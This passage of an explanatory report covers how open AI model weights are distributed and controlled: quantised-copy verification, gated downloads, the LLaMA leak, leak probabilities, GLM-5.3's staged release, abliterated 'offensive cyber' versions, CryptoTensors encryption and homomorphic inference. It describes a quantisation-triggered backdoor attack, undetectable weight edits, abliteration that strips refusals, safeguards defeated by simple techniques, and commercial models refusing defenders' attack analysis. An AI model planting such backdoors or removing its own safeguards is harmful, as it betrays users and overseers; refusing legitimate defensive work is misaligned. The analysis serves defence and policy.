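Publishing more information can fix this gap. In a trial with eight files from four repositories, Liu and Tsai could reproduce only one from the model card alone. Once they added the recipe and the right compiler setting, they reproduced seven exactly on a standard PC processor. When they recomputed an importance matrix from the same text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. The maker of the copy therefore has to publish the original matrix for others to reproduce the copy exactly.

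A looser check would be easier than requiring an exact match. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, would have the maker sign the hashes of the original, the copy and the conversion program, along with the size of the rounding error in each layer. A verifier would reject a copy with unusually large errors. But Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" through edits so small that all three of their statistical tests missed them. Their method failed on one of three prompts, but the result is still a good reason to insist on an exact match.

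Even an exact match doesn't protect users if the original is malicious. An attack presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, produces a model that seems harmless at full precision and misbehaves only after someone converts it to GGUF. An honest volunteer who repeated the conversion would get the same harmful file and report a match.

The user in this example has two simpler options. If the developer also publishes and signs a 4-bit version, the user can download it and check one signature. Otherwise, the user can download the signed original, verify it and quantise it at home. This means downloading about four times as much data, but the user doesn't have to trust a stranger's copy.

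## Deciding who may download, and trying to take a model back

A publisher worried about misuse can restrict who downloads a model's files. On Hugging Face, it can make the repository private or gated. Only the owner, or members of the organisation that owns it, can open a private repository. A gated repository has a public page, but users must request access before they can download the files.

### How a gate works

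Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* sets out the procedure, and the rules for models are the same:

1. The user signs in, opens the page in a browser and agrees to give the publisher a username and email address. The publisher can also ask for other details, such as the user's company, country and intended use.
2. Under automatic approval, which is the default, the user gets access immediately. Under manual approval, the request waits until the publisher accepts or rejects it.
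3. The user downloads the files in the browser, or gives an access token to a program that downloads them.

With automatic approval, nobody reads the user's answers before the user gets the files, so someone who names a made-up employer still gets access. The publisher gets a contact list and a record that each user agreed to the conditions, but turns almost nobody away. Manual approval can keep people out, although the publisher may have to decide from little more than a short form.

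Screening who may download a model can also keep out people with harmless plans. In *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, landrock0720, an independent researcher, asked Meta to reconsider a rejected request for SAM 3.1, a model that finds objects in images. The researcher wanted to use it to label pictures of industrial materials. Hugging Face doesn't let rejected users apply again, so the researcher had to post the appeal publicly on the model's page.

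A gate covers only one repository. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user who had already got the model from Meta's website couldn't get it on Hugging Face. Another user replied that Meta's staff decide on these requests and Hugging Face doesn't normally intervene. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, someone was still waiting for access to several Llama models. The suggested workaround was to download an ungated copy from Unsloth, which republishes popular models on the same hub.

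### What the publisher knows about its users

The publisher can download a report of all access requests, which lists each user's name, username and email address, the time of the request and whether the publisher has accepted it. The report doesn't show where the files went after download.

The publisher's report may not show everyone who has access, because one listed user can represent a whole company. Hugging Face grants access to individuals rather than organisations, but its *User access tokens* describes how a company can share one employee's access. The employee requests access to a gated model and creates a token that can read only that model, and the company then uses the token in its own systems. Limiting the token to one model is good security practice, since a leaked token would expose nothing else in the employee's account.

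Anyone who finds a leaked token can report it to Hugging Face, which disables it immediately and emails the owner. Disabling the token doesn't affect any copy of a gated model that a thief has already downloaded with it.

Hugging Face lets a publisher withdraw a user's approval at any time. The hub will then block the user's next request, but the model already on the user's disk is an ordinary file that still loads, even offline. The user also loses access to later versions, so withdrawing approval can leave them running an old model with a known flaw.

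### The LLaMA leak of 2023

The best-known failure of restricted access involved Meta's first LLaMA models. In February 2023, Meta announced four sizes of the model and offered the weights to researchers, whose applications it reviewed case by case. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to them on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent users send pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. People shared the weights even though the four models had about 117 billion parameters in total, or roughly 235 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

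Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the models continued to circulate. In July 2023, Meta released their successor, Llama 2, for research and most commercial uses.

### The chance of a leak

Suppose a publisher gives a model to n recipients, and each leaks it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. One leak is enough for the publisher to lose control of the model, because a copy of the file works as well as the original.

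| Chance that each recipient leaks | 50 recipients | 500 recipients | 5,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.3% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |

If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the model, a leak becomes more likely than not at 693 recipients. To keep the overall chance below 5% with 5,000 recipients, each recipient's chance of leaking it would have to be no more than about one in 100,000. Probably no application form could select people that reliably.

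In practice, recipients are neither equally careful nor independent. Suppose 49 of 50 recipients each have a 0.01% chance of leaking the model and the other has a 10% chance. The overall chance of a leak is then 10.4%, nearly all of it from that one recipient. The publisher would gain more from finding the careless recipient than from halving the list.

Recipients can also share a weakness. If 50 researchers use one copy on a university server, a break-in there is a single risk, and counting it 50 times overstates the total. But a publisher that considers only its recipients' behavior will miss other risks. An intruder like the one who breached Hugging Face in July 2026 might be able to copy a gated model without involving any approved user.

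If c is the chance of such a leak from the hub, the overall chance becomes 1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)^n. With c at 1% and p at 0.1%, it is 5.8% for 50 recipients and 1.5% for five. Shortening the list further can't bring the chance below 1%.

Nobody can measure p in advance, so the formula is more useful for comparing release plans than for predicting leaks. It suggests that a few dozen vetted testers could plausibly keep a secret for a few weeks, but thousands of approved users probably could not.

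### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Restricted access can also be temporary. On 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a 753-billion-parameter model, but held back the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai said it needed two more weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

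Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* quotes Z.ai's plan to have selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then broaden access through its own servers, and release the weights last. But subscribers to Z.ai's coding service, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says starts at $18 a month, could also use the model from the day of the announcement. Z.ai was still running the model on its own servers, where it screened requests and monitored the model's reasoning, and it could have closed an account or withdrawn the model.

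The weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai had acknowledged in advance that it could not control how people used or modified the model once they were released.

### What two weeks can achieve

Delaying the release of a model's weights gives defenders time to look for flaws in their own software before attackers can run the model privately. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that engineers at the web-hosting company Vercel tested GLM-5.3's ability to scan sites for bugs while the weights were still unavailable.

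Small systems can benefit within hours. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman describes asking an OpenAI model to check a simple personal website. The model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes, then fixed them in about an hour. Brockman is OpenAI's president and was recommending its products, but the example is believable for a site of that size.

Large software projects need longer, because people have to confirm each report, write a fix and get users to install it. Z.ai keeps a public register of flaws found through its security programme. On 18 August, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) counted 2,436 findings in it, of which Z.ai had disclosed 53. The other 2,383 were under embargo, with their details kept secret, usually to give developers time to fix the problem. Some may already have had fixes, so we can't tell from the register how many flaws remained open. Still, it seems unlikely that developers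 could have dealt with most of them by the end of the month.

Checking alone can take up much of that time. noze also describes an experiment in which AI agents caused 759 crashes in software that developers had already patched. People then reviewed the results by hand and narrowed them down to nine separate, previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Two weeks is also short compared with the usual gap between closed and open models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.3's predecessor was four to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tasks. Defenders with access to closed models therefore already had a head start, and Z.ai's delay lengthened it by perhaps a tenth.

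Anthropic made more use of that gap. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had access to a similar model. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and the vulnerabilities still have to be fixed after they are found. But a head start of several months allows much more repair work than one of two weeks.

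Interconnects argues that "this type of safety barely matters" if the weights are coming out anyway. That is largely true of Z.ai's monitoring, which doesn't apply to downloaded copies. It is less true of the delay, because until Z.ai published the weights, it could still have kept the model on its servers if the testers had found something alarming.

We don't know whether Z.ai seriously considered stopping. KIberblick points out that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. Fasano and colleagues later found that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in most of their tests. A publisher could make such a delay more convincing by announcing beforehand which test results would lead it to cancel the release.

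### What a recall would require

To recall a model, its publisher would need to know where every released copy is and be able to make each one unusable.

Copies of GLM-5.3 spread quickly after its release. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a follow-up to the article above, reports that by 2 September, five days after the weights appeared, Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads from Z.ai's main repository and another 74,544 of Unsloth's quantised copies. Later, Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 quantised versions and three fine-tuned ones. Download counts don't measure how many people have the model, since a single download can supply a whole company.

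If Z.ai had decided in September to withdraw GLM-5.3, it could have deleted its own repository. It could have found Unsloth's copies with a simple search, but only Unsloth or Hugging Face could have removed them. It could also have found and contacted the cloud companies that sell access to the model, since they advertise it, but it couldn't have switched off their copies. It would probably never have learned about a copy on a private server with no internet connection.

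A gate would have helped only with the first requirement. Z.ai would have had a list of names and email addresses and could have asked everyone on it to delete the model. Some would have done so, but Z.ai could not have checked who had, and the list would not have included anyone who got a copy from an approved user.

The second requirement is harder to meet with ordinary files. A publisher that encrypts the weights and can later withdraw the decryption key might be able to control even copies it can't find, but GLM-5.3 runs without a key.

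### What Hugging Face removes

Unlike a publisher, a hub can disable other people's repositories, but only on its own site. In the Mir2k case, Hugging Face disabled a malicious model while the same file remained available on Ollama.

Even on its own site, a hub has to decide which models to remove. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on several versions of GLM-5.3 that users had altered. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed one by a user called Audnai. The model's name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests.

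A second abliterated GLM-5.3 from Audnai was still available in November. A version from another user, dealignai, was also still available, and its page described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others up.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but it is hard to decide what a model is designed for. A model that refuses nothing will help with an attack and also with a security test that a cautious model would decline. The company may have treated the words "for offensive cyber" as evidence of intent, although that wouldn't explain why dealignai's model stayed up. If Hugging Face removed the model because of its name, uploaders can avoid removal by choosing a blander one.

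The surviving Audnai model is gated, so users must accept conditions before they can download the files. However, the person who runs the gate also removed the model's safeguards, and a gate protects against misuse only if the person running it wants to prevent it.

### Whether removal makes a difference

Some argue that removal is futile because anyone with the skill and hardware can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards again as long as the original weights are available. Free software such as Heretic automates much of the work. Deleting an altered version also doesn't affect people who have already downloaded it, and others can find alternatives. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed.

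Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that this is different from offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed. Many would-be attackers are not determined or skilled. They may search a well-known site, try what they find and give up if it doesn't work.

Removing a model from Hugging Face hinders its spread much more if the model is large than if it fits on a memory stick. KIberblick lists versions of GLM-5.3 from 217 GB, with a considerable loss of quality, to 1,508 GB. Sending the smallest version to one other person would take about a day on a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. Hugging Face stores such files and delivers them quickly to anyone who asks, and few other sites would do the same for a model built for attacks. The LLaMA leak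 showed that BitTorrent can distribute files of about the same total size as the smallest version, but people first have to hear about the download and trust it.

Removing models can also hurt defenders. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that when Hugging Face investigated its own breach in July, commercial models refused to analyse the attack data, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, Boudier (2026) advises security teams to set up their own open model before they need one. This is a reason to keep capable open models available, but a weaker reason to host a version whose makers advertise that they tested it by generating working ransomware.

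Removing a model seems worthwhile when it is plainly meant for attacks, is too large to share casually and has not been up for long. Removal makes the model harder to find and get, mostly for people who would not have made their own. Speed matters a good deal because every copy downloaded before the removal remains usable.

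## Encrypting the model file and releasing the key on conditions

A publisher can't recall an ordinary model file, because the file works without further help from the publisher. Anyone can copy an encrypted file, but nobody can run it without a key, and the publisher can decide who gets the key and when.

CryptoTensors, an encrypted variant of Safetensors that Zhu and colleagues described in December 2025, is one of the most detailed designs for encrypting language models. According to its documentation, the library now supports two versions of the format. Version 1 encrypts each tensor, or block of weights, in one piece, while version 2 divides it into 2 MiB chunks.

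### Two layers of keys

CryptoTensors gives each tensor its own key. It encrypts the tensor with that key, then encrypts the key itself with a master key and stores the result in the file's header. Engineers call the second step wrapping the key. If T₁ is the first tensor, k₁ its key and K the master key, the file contains:

- E(k₁, T₁), the encrypted tensor
- E(K, k₁), the wrapped key

The same goes for every other tensor. Someone who has the file needs K, and only K, to unwrap all the tensor keys and decrypt the whole model.

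The usual cipher is AES-GCM, although the library now also offers ChaCha20-Poly1305. Both ciphers also produce a 16-byte check value called a tag. When a program decrypts a tensor, it checks the tag and rejects the data if even one bit has changed.

Both ciphers need a number called a nonce, which must never repeat under the same key. A repeat would reveal information about the data and could help an attacker forge tags. In its source code, CryptoTensors draws a random 12-byte nonce when it encrypts a piece of data. For version 2, it derives each chunk's nonce by adding the chunk's number to a counter in the tensor's starting nonce. Because every tensor has its own key, the library uses only a few nonces with each key, and a repeat is extremely unlikely.

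The second layer lets the publisher change the master key without encrypting the weights again. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 707 tensors and takes up 65.6 GB. To change its master key, the publisher only has to rewrap 707 keys of 32 bytes each, or about 23 KB of data. A publisher could therefore sell the same encrypted weights to many customers and give each a different header and master key. Hugging Face's storage system could still match most chunks across these copies, which it can't normally do with encrypted files.

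However, a new master key doesn't shut out someone who has already unwrapped the tensor keys. Those keys stay the same, so they also open the file with the new header. To keep that person out of a later release, the publisher has to re-encrypt the weights with new tensor keys.

### Why the header stays readable

Encrypting the whole file at once would be simpler, but a program could then no longer load just the tensors it needs. It couldn't read the header, so it wouldn't know where each tensor begins. Even if it knew, it would have to process all 65.6 GB or trust data it hadn't checked, because AES-GCM would produce a single tag for the whole file.

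Decrypting the whole file would be especially wasteful when several GPUs share a model. If the program for each of eight GPUs had to decrypt the full 65.6 GB, together they would process 525 GB. AES-GCM also can't encrypt more than about 68.7 GB as one message, which is too little for many larger models.

CryptoTensors avoids these problems by leaving the header readable and encrypting each tensor separately. In version 1, a program must still decrypt a whole tensor even when it needs only part of it, which is common when GPUs share the work. The smaller chunks in version 2 should help with this, and they let several processor cores work on one tensor at once.

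The master key encrypts only the tensor keys in the header. One line in the documentation says it encrypts the entire header, but this can't be literally true, since the program has to read the header to find out which key it needs.

If the header is readable, an outsider can use the tensors' names and shapes to work out the architecture and the number of parameters, and can often guess which public model the publisher started from.

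### Saving and loading a model

To save an encrypted model, the publisher gives the library a master key, a private signing key and, if it wants, an access policy. The library then does the following:

1. It creates a key for each tensor that the publisher wants to encrypt.
2. It encrypts the tensor and keeps the nonce and tag. The encrypted tensor is exactly as long as the original, so its position in the file doesn't change.
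3. It wraps each tensor key with the master key.
4. It writes the wrapped keys, nonces, tags and policy into the header, along with a note of where to find the master key. The note doesn't contain the key itself.
5. It signs the header with Ed25519 and writes the file.

One short signature protects both the header and the encrypted weights. It covers the header directly, and the header contains the tags used to detect any change to the encrypted tensors.

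To load the model, the user's program works through the header first:

1. It looks for the field that describes the keys. If the field is missing, it treats the file as ordinary Safetensors.
2. It gets the publisher's public key and checks the signature.
3. It checks the local part of the policy. This may involve collecting facts about the computer, such as a device identifier or an attestation report (a signed statement by the hardware about what is running).
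4. It gets the master key from the user's own computer or from a key broker, a server that releases keys only when certain conditions are met. The program sends a broker the header and the facts it has collected. The broker checks the signature and the policy for itself, then returns the master key.
5. Whenever the program needs a tensor, it unwraps that tensor's key, decrypts the tensor and keeps the result in memory.

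The first two steps may have weaknesses. An attacker who has taken over a publisher's account on the hub could replace the encrypted model with an unencrypted, unsigned one, and a program that followed these steps would load it. The program also uses information in the header to find the public key. If it accepted keys from any source named there, an attacker could sign an altered model and direct the program to their own key. Users are safer if they accept only encrypted files and take the public key only from a source they already trust.

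### Local and remote policies

According to the source code of CryptoTensors, a policy has two parts. The user's program checks one when it loads the model, and the broker checks the other before it releases the key. Publishers write both in Rego, a language for access rules. A rule might require a certain machine or block the key's release after a certain date.

Local rules can't stop a determined user. The library is open source, so someone who has the master key can remove the check or write a program that skips it. The rules still help prevent honest mistakes, such as an employee loading a confidential model on the wrong server.

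The remote part is stronger because the user can't change the broker's software. But the broker relies on what the user's computer reports, and a modified program could send a false device identifier. Special hardware can make such reports harder to fake.

### The cost in time and memory

Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for using models, and in vLLM, a program for serving a model to many users at once. These are the results for the largest one:

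| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary Safetensors | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Loading in Transformers | 21.2 seconds | 107.7 seconds |
| Loading in vLLM | 7.6 seconds | 111.9 seconds |
| Generation in Transformers | 10.29 tokens per second | 10.36 tokens per second |
| Generation in vLLM | 43.09 tokens per second | 42.93 tokens per second |
| Peak main memory in Transformers | 6.4 GB | 10.2 GB |

Encryption had almost no effect on generation speed, because the program decrypts the weights once and then uses the decrypted weights. The file grew by about 178 KB, or 0.0003%. Version 2 stores a tag for each of roughly 31,000 chunks, which would add at least half a megabyte, still a negligible amount.

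Loading became about five times slower in Transformers and 15 times slower in vLLM. The paper reports that loading in vLLM was about eight times slower on average, but the six pairs of loading times it lists give an average of 13 times.

The cipher caused little of this delay. Zhu and colleagues found that loading a single tensor of about 300 MiB in PyTorch took 0.41 seconds. Copying the encrypted data took 45% of that time, turning the result into a Python object took 41%, and decryption took 13.5%. At that speed, decrypting all of Qwen3-32B would take about 12 seconds, whereas encryption added 86 seconds to loading in Transformers.

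The current library lets PyTorch use the decrypted data directly instead of making another copy for Python. This should remove much of the second delay, though it requires Python 3.11 or later.

The comparison also makes encryption look worse than it would on many computers. The test server kept its models on a hard disk, which typically reads about 0.2 GB per second, but vLLM loaded 65.6 GB in 7.6 seconds, almost certainly because the file was still in the server's 512 GB of memory from an earlier run. Loading the model from a hard disk for the first time would take more than five minutes without encryption, so an extra minute and a half would matter less.

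The delay also matters more if the model has to load often. A hospital that starts a model once a month would hardly notice it, but a cloud company that starts new servers whenever demand rises would face the delay each time, and its customers might have to wait.

### Whom the encryption stops

In the threat model, the attacker has the file but not the key, and the publisher trusts the broker. Under these assumptions the protection is very strong, since nobody can feasibly guess a 256-bit key.

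An intruder who broke into a hub, as one did at Hugging Face in July 2026, would find only encrypted weights, and so would someone who stole a customer's access token. An encrypted model file also stays unreadable to malware that copies it from a running computer, whereas disk encryption doesn't help once the owner has unlocked the disk.

This protection depends on where the key is kept. The library can read keys from a file or from the computer's settings, where the same malware could find them. With a broker, the publisher no longer has to trust the hub with the weights, but an intruder at the broker could steal the master keys of every model it serves. If the broker is offline, nobody can load a model that depends on it. The broker's operator also learns which customer loads which model and when, and many people who run models at home would dislike that.

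Encryption also makes the secret much smaller. Without it, a thief has to move the 65.6 GB model file, which takes time and may attract attention. If the encrypted file is already public, the thief needs only the 32-byte master key. The key is easier to guard because it is so small, for example in a device built to hold keys, but it is also easier for an employee to leak.

### After the program has decrypted the weights

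CryptoTensors keeps each decrypted tensor in memory to avoid decrypting it again. In PyTorch, Zhu and colleagues measured 0.46 seconds for the first use of a large tensor and 0.19 seconds for the second. The decrypted copy sits in ordinary memory, where the computer's owner can access it.

A customer who is allowed to load the model can make an unprotected copy with two short commands, one to load it and one to save it. The library's loading function returns ordinary tensors, and its saving function writes an ordinary file if the user doesn't supply any keys.

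KoalaVault, a company that runs a key broker for CryptoTensors, tries to make this harder. Its software logs in with the customer's account key, checks that nobody has modified the program that runs the model, and only then fetches the decryption keys. It keeps those keys out of Python, where a user could easily print them. The company doesn't publish the software's source code.

Someone who wants the model doesn't need the keys if they can get the decrypted weights. In KoalaVault's introductory example, a Python program opens an encrypted model and reads a tensor from it. The integrity check may catch a modified version of vLLM, but the computer's owner can still try to read the weights from memory. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that ordinary inference needs direct access to the weight values, so encryption alone can't prevent this.

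A broker gives the publisher a limited form of recall. If the publisher discovers that a model is dangerous, it can tell the broker to stop releasing the key. Anyone who has the file but has never had the key then can't open it. Customers who get the key from the broker each time they load the model can't load it again, but a server that is already running the model can keep using it until someone restarts the server. Customers who have saved the key or the decrypted weights can keep using the model indefinitely.

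By withholding the key, a publisher can stop people from using a model they have already downloaded, which isn't possible with an ordinary file. This works best on customers who follow the rules, though they would probably also have deleted an unencrypted model if asked. It also works on people who obtained the file but never got permission to use it. It doesn't work on a customer who has already made an unencrypted copy.

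### Other ways to encrypt a model

Companies encrypted models long before CryptoTensors, mostly to protect the small models inside their apps. OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, leaves encryption to the app's developer. The app decrypts the model into temporary memory, then passes it to OpenVINO. A blog post by OpenVINO (2023) accurately describes this as a way to protect the model "in disk".

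Microsoft's *Use encrypted models with Windows ML* takes the same approach. Its sample program encrypts the whole model file, decrypts it in memory and loads it from there. It uses AES-CBC, which hides the contents but doesn't detect changes, so a developer would need to add a signature or another check. The game engine Unity also encrypts a model's description together with its weights, according to Unity's *Encrypt a model*. This hides the architecture, which CryptoTensors leaves visible.

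For large language models, the closest alternative is Tensorizer, from the cloud company CoreWeave. According to tensorizer's *Tensor Encryption*, it encrypts weights in chunks of up to 2 MiB with a single key. It leaves names and shapes readable and doesn't detect changes to them. It also doesn't detect whether someone has reordered chunks or cut some off. Unlike CryptoTensors, it refuses unencrypted weights if the user has asked for decryption.

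| | What it encrypts | Loads only what it needs | Detects changes | Conditions on the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoTensors | The tensors the publisher chooses | Yes | To the header and encrypted tensors | Local and remote policies |
| Tensorizer | All weights | Yes | To the contents of each chunk only | None |
| OpenVINO and Windows ML examples | The whole model | No | No | None |

Tensorizer is also much faster. It can encrypt or decrypt 31 GiB per second on about 26 processor cores, so Qwen3-32B would take about two seconds. It can also decrypt one part of a model while downloading the next. This speed suggests that most of the delay in CryptoTensors comes from how Zhu and colleagues wrote the first version, and that better software could remove it.

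### Who uses encrypted models

Encrypted loading is already available in widely used software. vLLM's *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer* lists support for encrypted tensors. Tinfoil, a hosting service, lets customers run encrypted models alongside ordinary ones from Hugging Face. Both mainly suit companies that want to protect their own models on rented servers.

There is much less evidence of publishers distributing encrypted models to the public. KoalaVault's *Koava* tool can encrypt a model, upload it to KoalaVault and create a Hugging Face repository for it with a single command. The user can make the repository public. KoalaVault released version 0.1.1 in February 2026, but no well-known model appears to use the format.

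Installing the software is one obstacle. Programs built for Safetensors don't decrypt these files, so users must either change their code or replace the Safetensors package with another of the same name, which the CryptoTensors project offers on GitHub. Thousands of developers rely on the original package, and the replacement comes from a much smaller project. Users have good reason to hesitate before switching, because attackers often imitate trusted software.

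CryptoTensors extends only the Safetensors format, not GGUF. Home users who need a 4-bit copy of an open-weight model can usually download one that someone else has made. With an encrypted model, they would have to wait for the publisher to make one.

The more basic obstacle is that few publishers need this combination. Publishers that want as many users as possible release ordinary files, while those that want secrecy usually keep the model on their own servers. An encrypted download makes most sense when a customer can't send data to the publisher and the publisher doesn't want to give away the weights, as might happen when a company sells a medical model to hospitals. That company would know its customers and have contracts with them, so it would not have to rely on encryption alone.

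### Is an encrypted model open-weight?

Encryption can make it harder to say whether anyone can get a model's weights in readable form, as three cases show.

A company puts an encrypted model on Hugging Face and sells the key for $500 a year. Anyone can download the file, copy it to another site and check its signature, but only customers can run the model. Like other encrypted models on public hubs, it isn't open-weight. Some researchers call a model "open-access" if anyone can download it but it works properly only with the creator's permission.

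It is less clear whether the model is open-weight if the key costs $1 and the company sells it to everyone. Getting the weights would then be hardly more difficult than ticking a box on a gated repository, and models behind such a box still count as open-weight. If the company sends customers the key, they can read, fine-tune and quantise the weights, so the model is open-weight in practice. If a broker gives the key only to approved software, customers can run the model but don't get a readable copy, so it remains closed until one of them extracts the weights and posts them.

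**A key published later.** Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model. It could instead have uploaded an encrypted file on the day of the announcement and published the key two weeks later. Users could have downloaded the full 1,508 GB in advance, and everyone could have started using the model at the same moment. They could also have checked that the model hadn't changed since the announcement.

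An encrypted model is closed until its key is published and open-weight from then on. A promise to publish the key doesn't make the model open, since the publisher could change its mind or lose the key. The publisher can't take back a published key, so encryption can delay the release but gives no control afterwards.

This plan would also have been riskier for Z.ai than holding back the weights. During the two weeks, anyone who obtained the key could have unlocked every copy already downloaded. If Z.ai had changed the weights to strengthen the model's safeguards, it would have had to upload a new file, and a leaked key could still have unlocked copies of the old one.

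**An open base model with encrypted fine-tuned tensors.** A law firm fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents, encrypts only the tensors that changed and publishes the result. The base model is still open-weight, but the firm's version isn't, because the public can't read the changed tensors. Someone without the key could replace them with the original tensors, but that would only reproduce the base model.

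The firm has to encrypt every tensor that changed. If it leaves one readable, anyone can subtract the original tensor and see exactly how training changed it. Full fine-tuning usually changes nearly all of a model's tensors, so the firm could publish little unencrypted. The approach works better if the firm trains only a few tensors.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest encrypting only some of the tensors to save time, since earlier research found that a small share of a model's weights matters far more than the rest. In their test on Qwen3-8B, which has 399 tensors, encrypting a random 10% made saving the model about 5% slower, compared with 56% for encrypting them all.

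But this experiment measured only speed, so it doesn't show whether partial encryption protects the model. An attacker might replace the encrypted tensors with ones from a related model, or train new ones while leaving the readable ones unchanged. A publisher that wants to rely on partial encryption should try such attacks first. Otherwise it is safer to encrypt the whole model, since the main drawback is a slower start.

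## The argument that whoever runs a model can copy it

Once a program has decrypted a model to run it, the computer's owner can try to read the weights from memory. A short argument suggests that no software can prevent this:

1. To run a model, a computer must have its weights in usable form.
2. The local user controls the computer.
3. Whoever controls a computer can read anything usable on it.

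It follows that the local user can copy the weights.

Whoever runs an ordinary model file can obviously copy the model, because anyone can read the file. The argument matters to a publisher, such as a company that sells a medical model to hospitals, that wants customers to run a model on their own hardware without getting its weights. Researchers have tried to get around every premise of the argument. Homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation and program obfuscation aim to run a model without its weights ever being in readable form. Trusted hardware takes part of the computer out of its owner's control. Scrambled weights are readable but give wrong answers without a key.

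"Copy" can mean two things. A readable copy contains the weights as ordinary numbers, which the user can inspect, fine-tune or quantise. A working copy is any set of files that gives the same answers on another computer, even if nobody can interpret them. Working copies are harder to prevent. If a computer can run a model offline and its owner can copy everything stored on it, the copied files will also run on an identical computer, however well the weights are hidden. To stop this, the model must depend on something the user can't copy, such as a secret inside a chip or a server that takes part in every run.

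### The comparison with films

Digital rights management (DRM), technology that limits what customers can do with the films, music or books they buy, ran into the same problem. Film studios encrypted DVDs, but a player had to decrypt the film to show it, so every player contained a key. In 1999, programmers released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs and let people save films as ordinary files. Even if nobody could take a player apart, a viewer could still point a camera at the screen, a loophole engineers call the analog hole.

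*Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) describes a general version of the problem. People hand over a key for one purpose, but the key usually allows more than that purpose requires. For example, a hospital may give an analytics firm a key to compute infection rates, but the same key decrypts every patient's record. Similarly, a customer needs the publisher's key to run an encrypted model but can also use it to save a copy.

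Mittal and Thakkar write that once someone holds the readable data, "no key can take it back". This is because a key controls decryption, and the readable data no longer depends on the key afterwards. They call this the release problem and compare it to the analog hole. They don't offer a formal proof, which would need a mathematical definition of release.

Protections against misuse can be divided into three kinds. Confinement makes misuse computationally infeasible. With mediation, a trusted component blocks it. With accountability, misuse is possible but traceable. Only mediation and accountability can help once the weights are released, so a publisher that wants confinement must not release them.

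Publishers may find a model easier to protect than a film, because people who use a model need only its answers, and the weights could in principle stay hidden. A customer has to see the whole film, so a recording captures everything of value.

### Computing with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 3 becomes 27. A computer that sees only 8 and 27 can multiply them to get 216, which leaves a remainder of 18. The owner of the secret key, 7, raises 18 to the 7th power and takes the remainder again to get 6, the product of 2 and 3.

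An attacker can easily break this toy scheme by trying all 33 possibilities, and the scheme only handles multiplication. Fully homomorphic encryption also supports addition, and addition and multiplication together are enough to approximate every computation in a language model. Most recent systems for language models use a method called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into each encrypted block and works with approximate values.

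Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* why running a language model on encrypted data takes so much computation. CKKS can't directly compute the model's exponentials, divisions and square roots, so designers replace them with polynomials. A wider range of inputs needs a higher-degree polynomial, and under the bound the paper uses, doubling the range doubles the degree guaranteed to be enough. Language models produce a few unusually large intermediate values, which designers have to reduce first. Multiplications also use up an encrypted block's capacity for further computation, and the computer must restore it with a slow step called bootstrapping.

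The time needed to run a model on encrypted data has fallen quickly. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reports the fastest of the times below. BERT-Base is a small language model from 2018, and Llama-3-8B has about 8 billion parameters. THOR is an earlier system for running BERT-Base, which Fan and colleagues adapted to Llama as a baseline. The Llama times are for one pass over a prompt of 128 encrypted tokens.

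| Model | Hardware | System | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | One A100 GPU | THOR | 602 seconds |
| BERT-Base | One A100 GPU | You and colleagues | 24.6 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B | One H100 GPU | THOR, adapted | 1,651.9 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B | One H100 GPU | Fan and colleagues | 366.4 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B | One H100 GPU | You and colleagues | 94.5 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B | Eight H100 GPUs | You and colleagues | 25.3 seconds |

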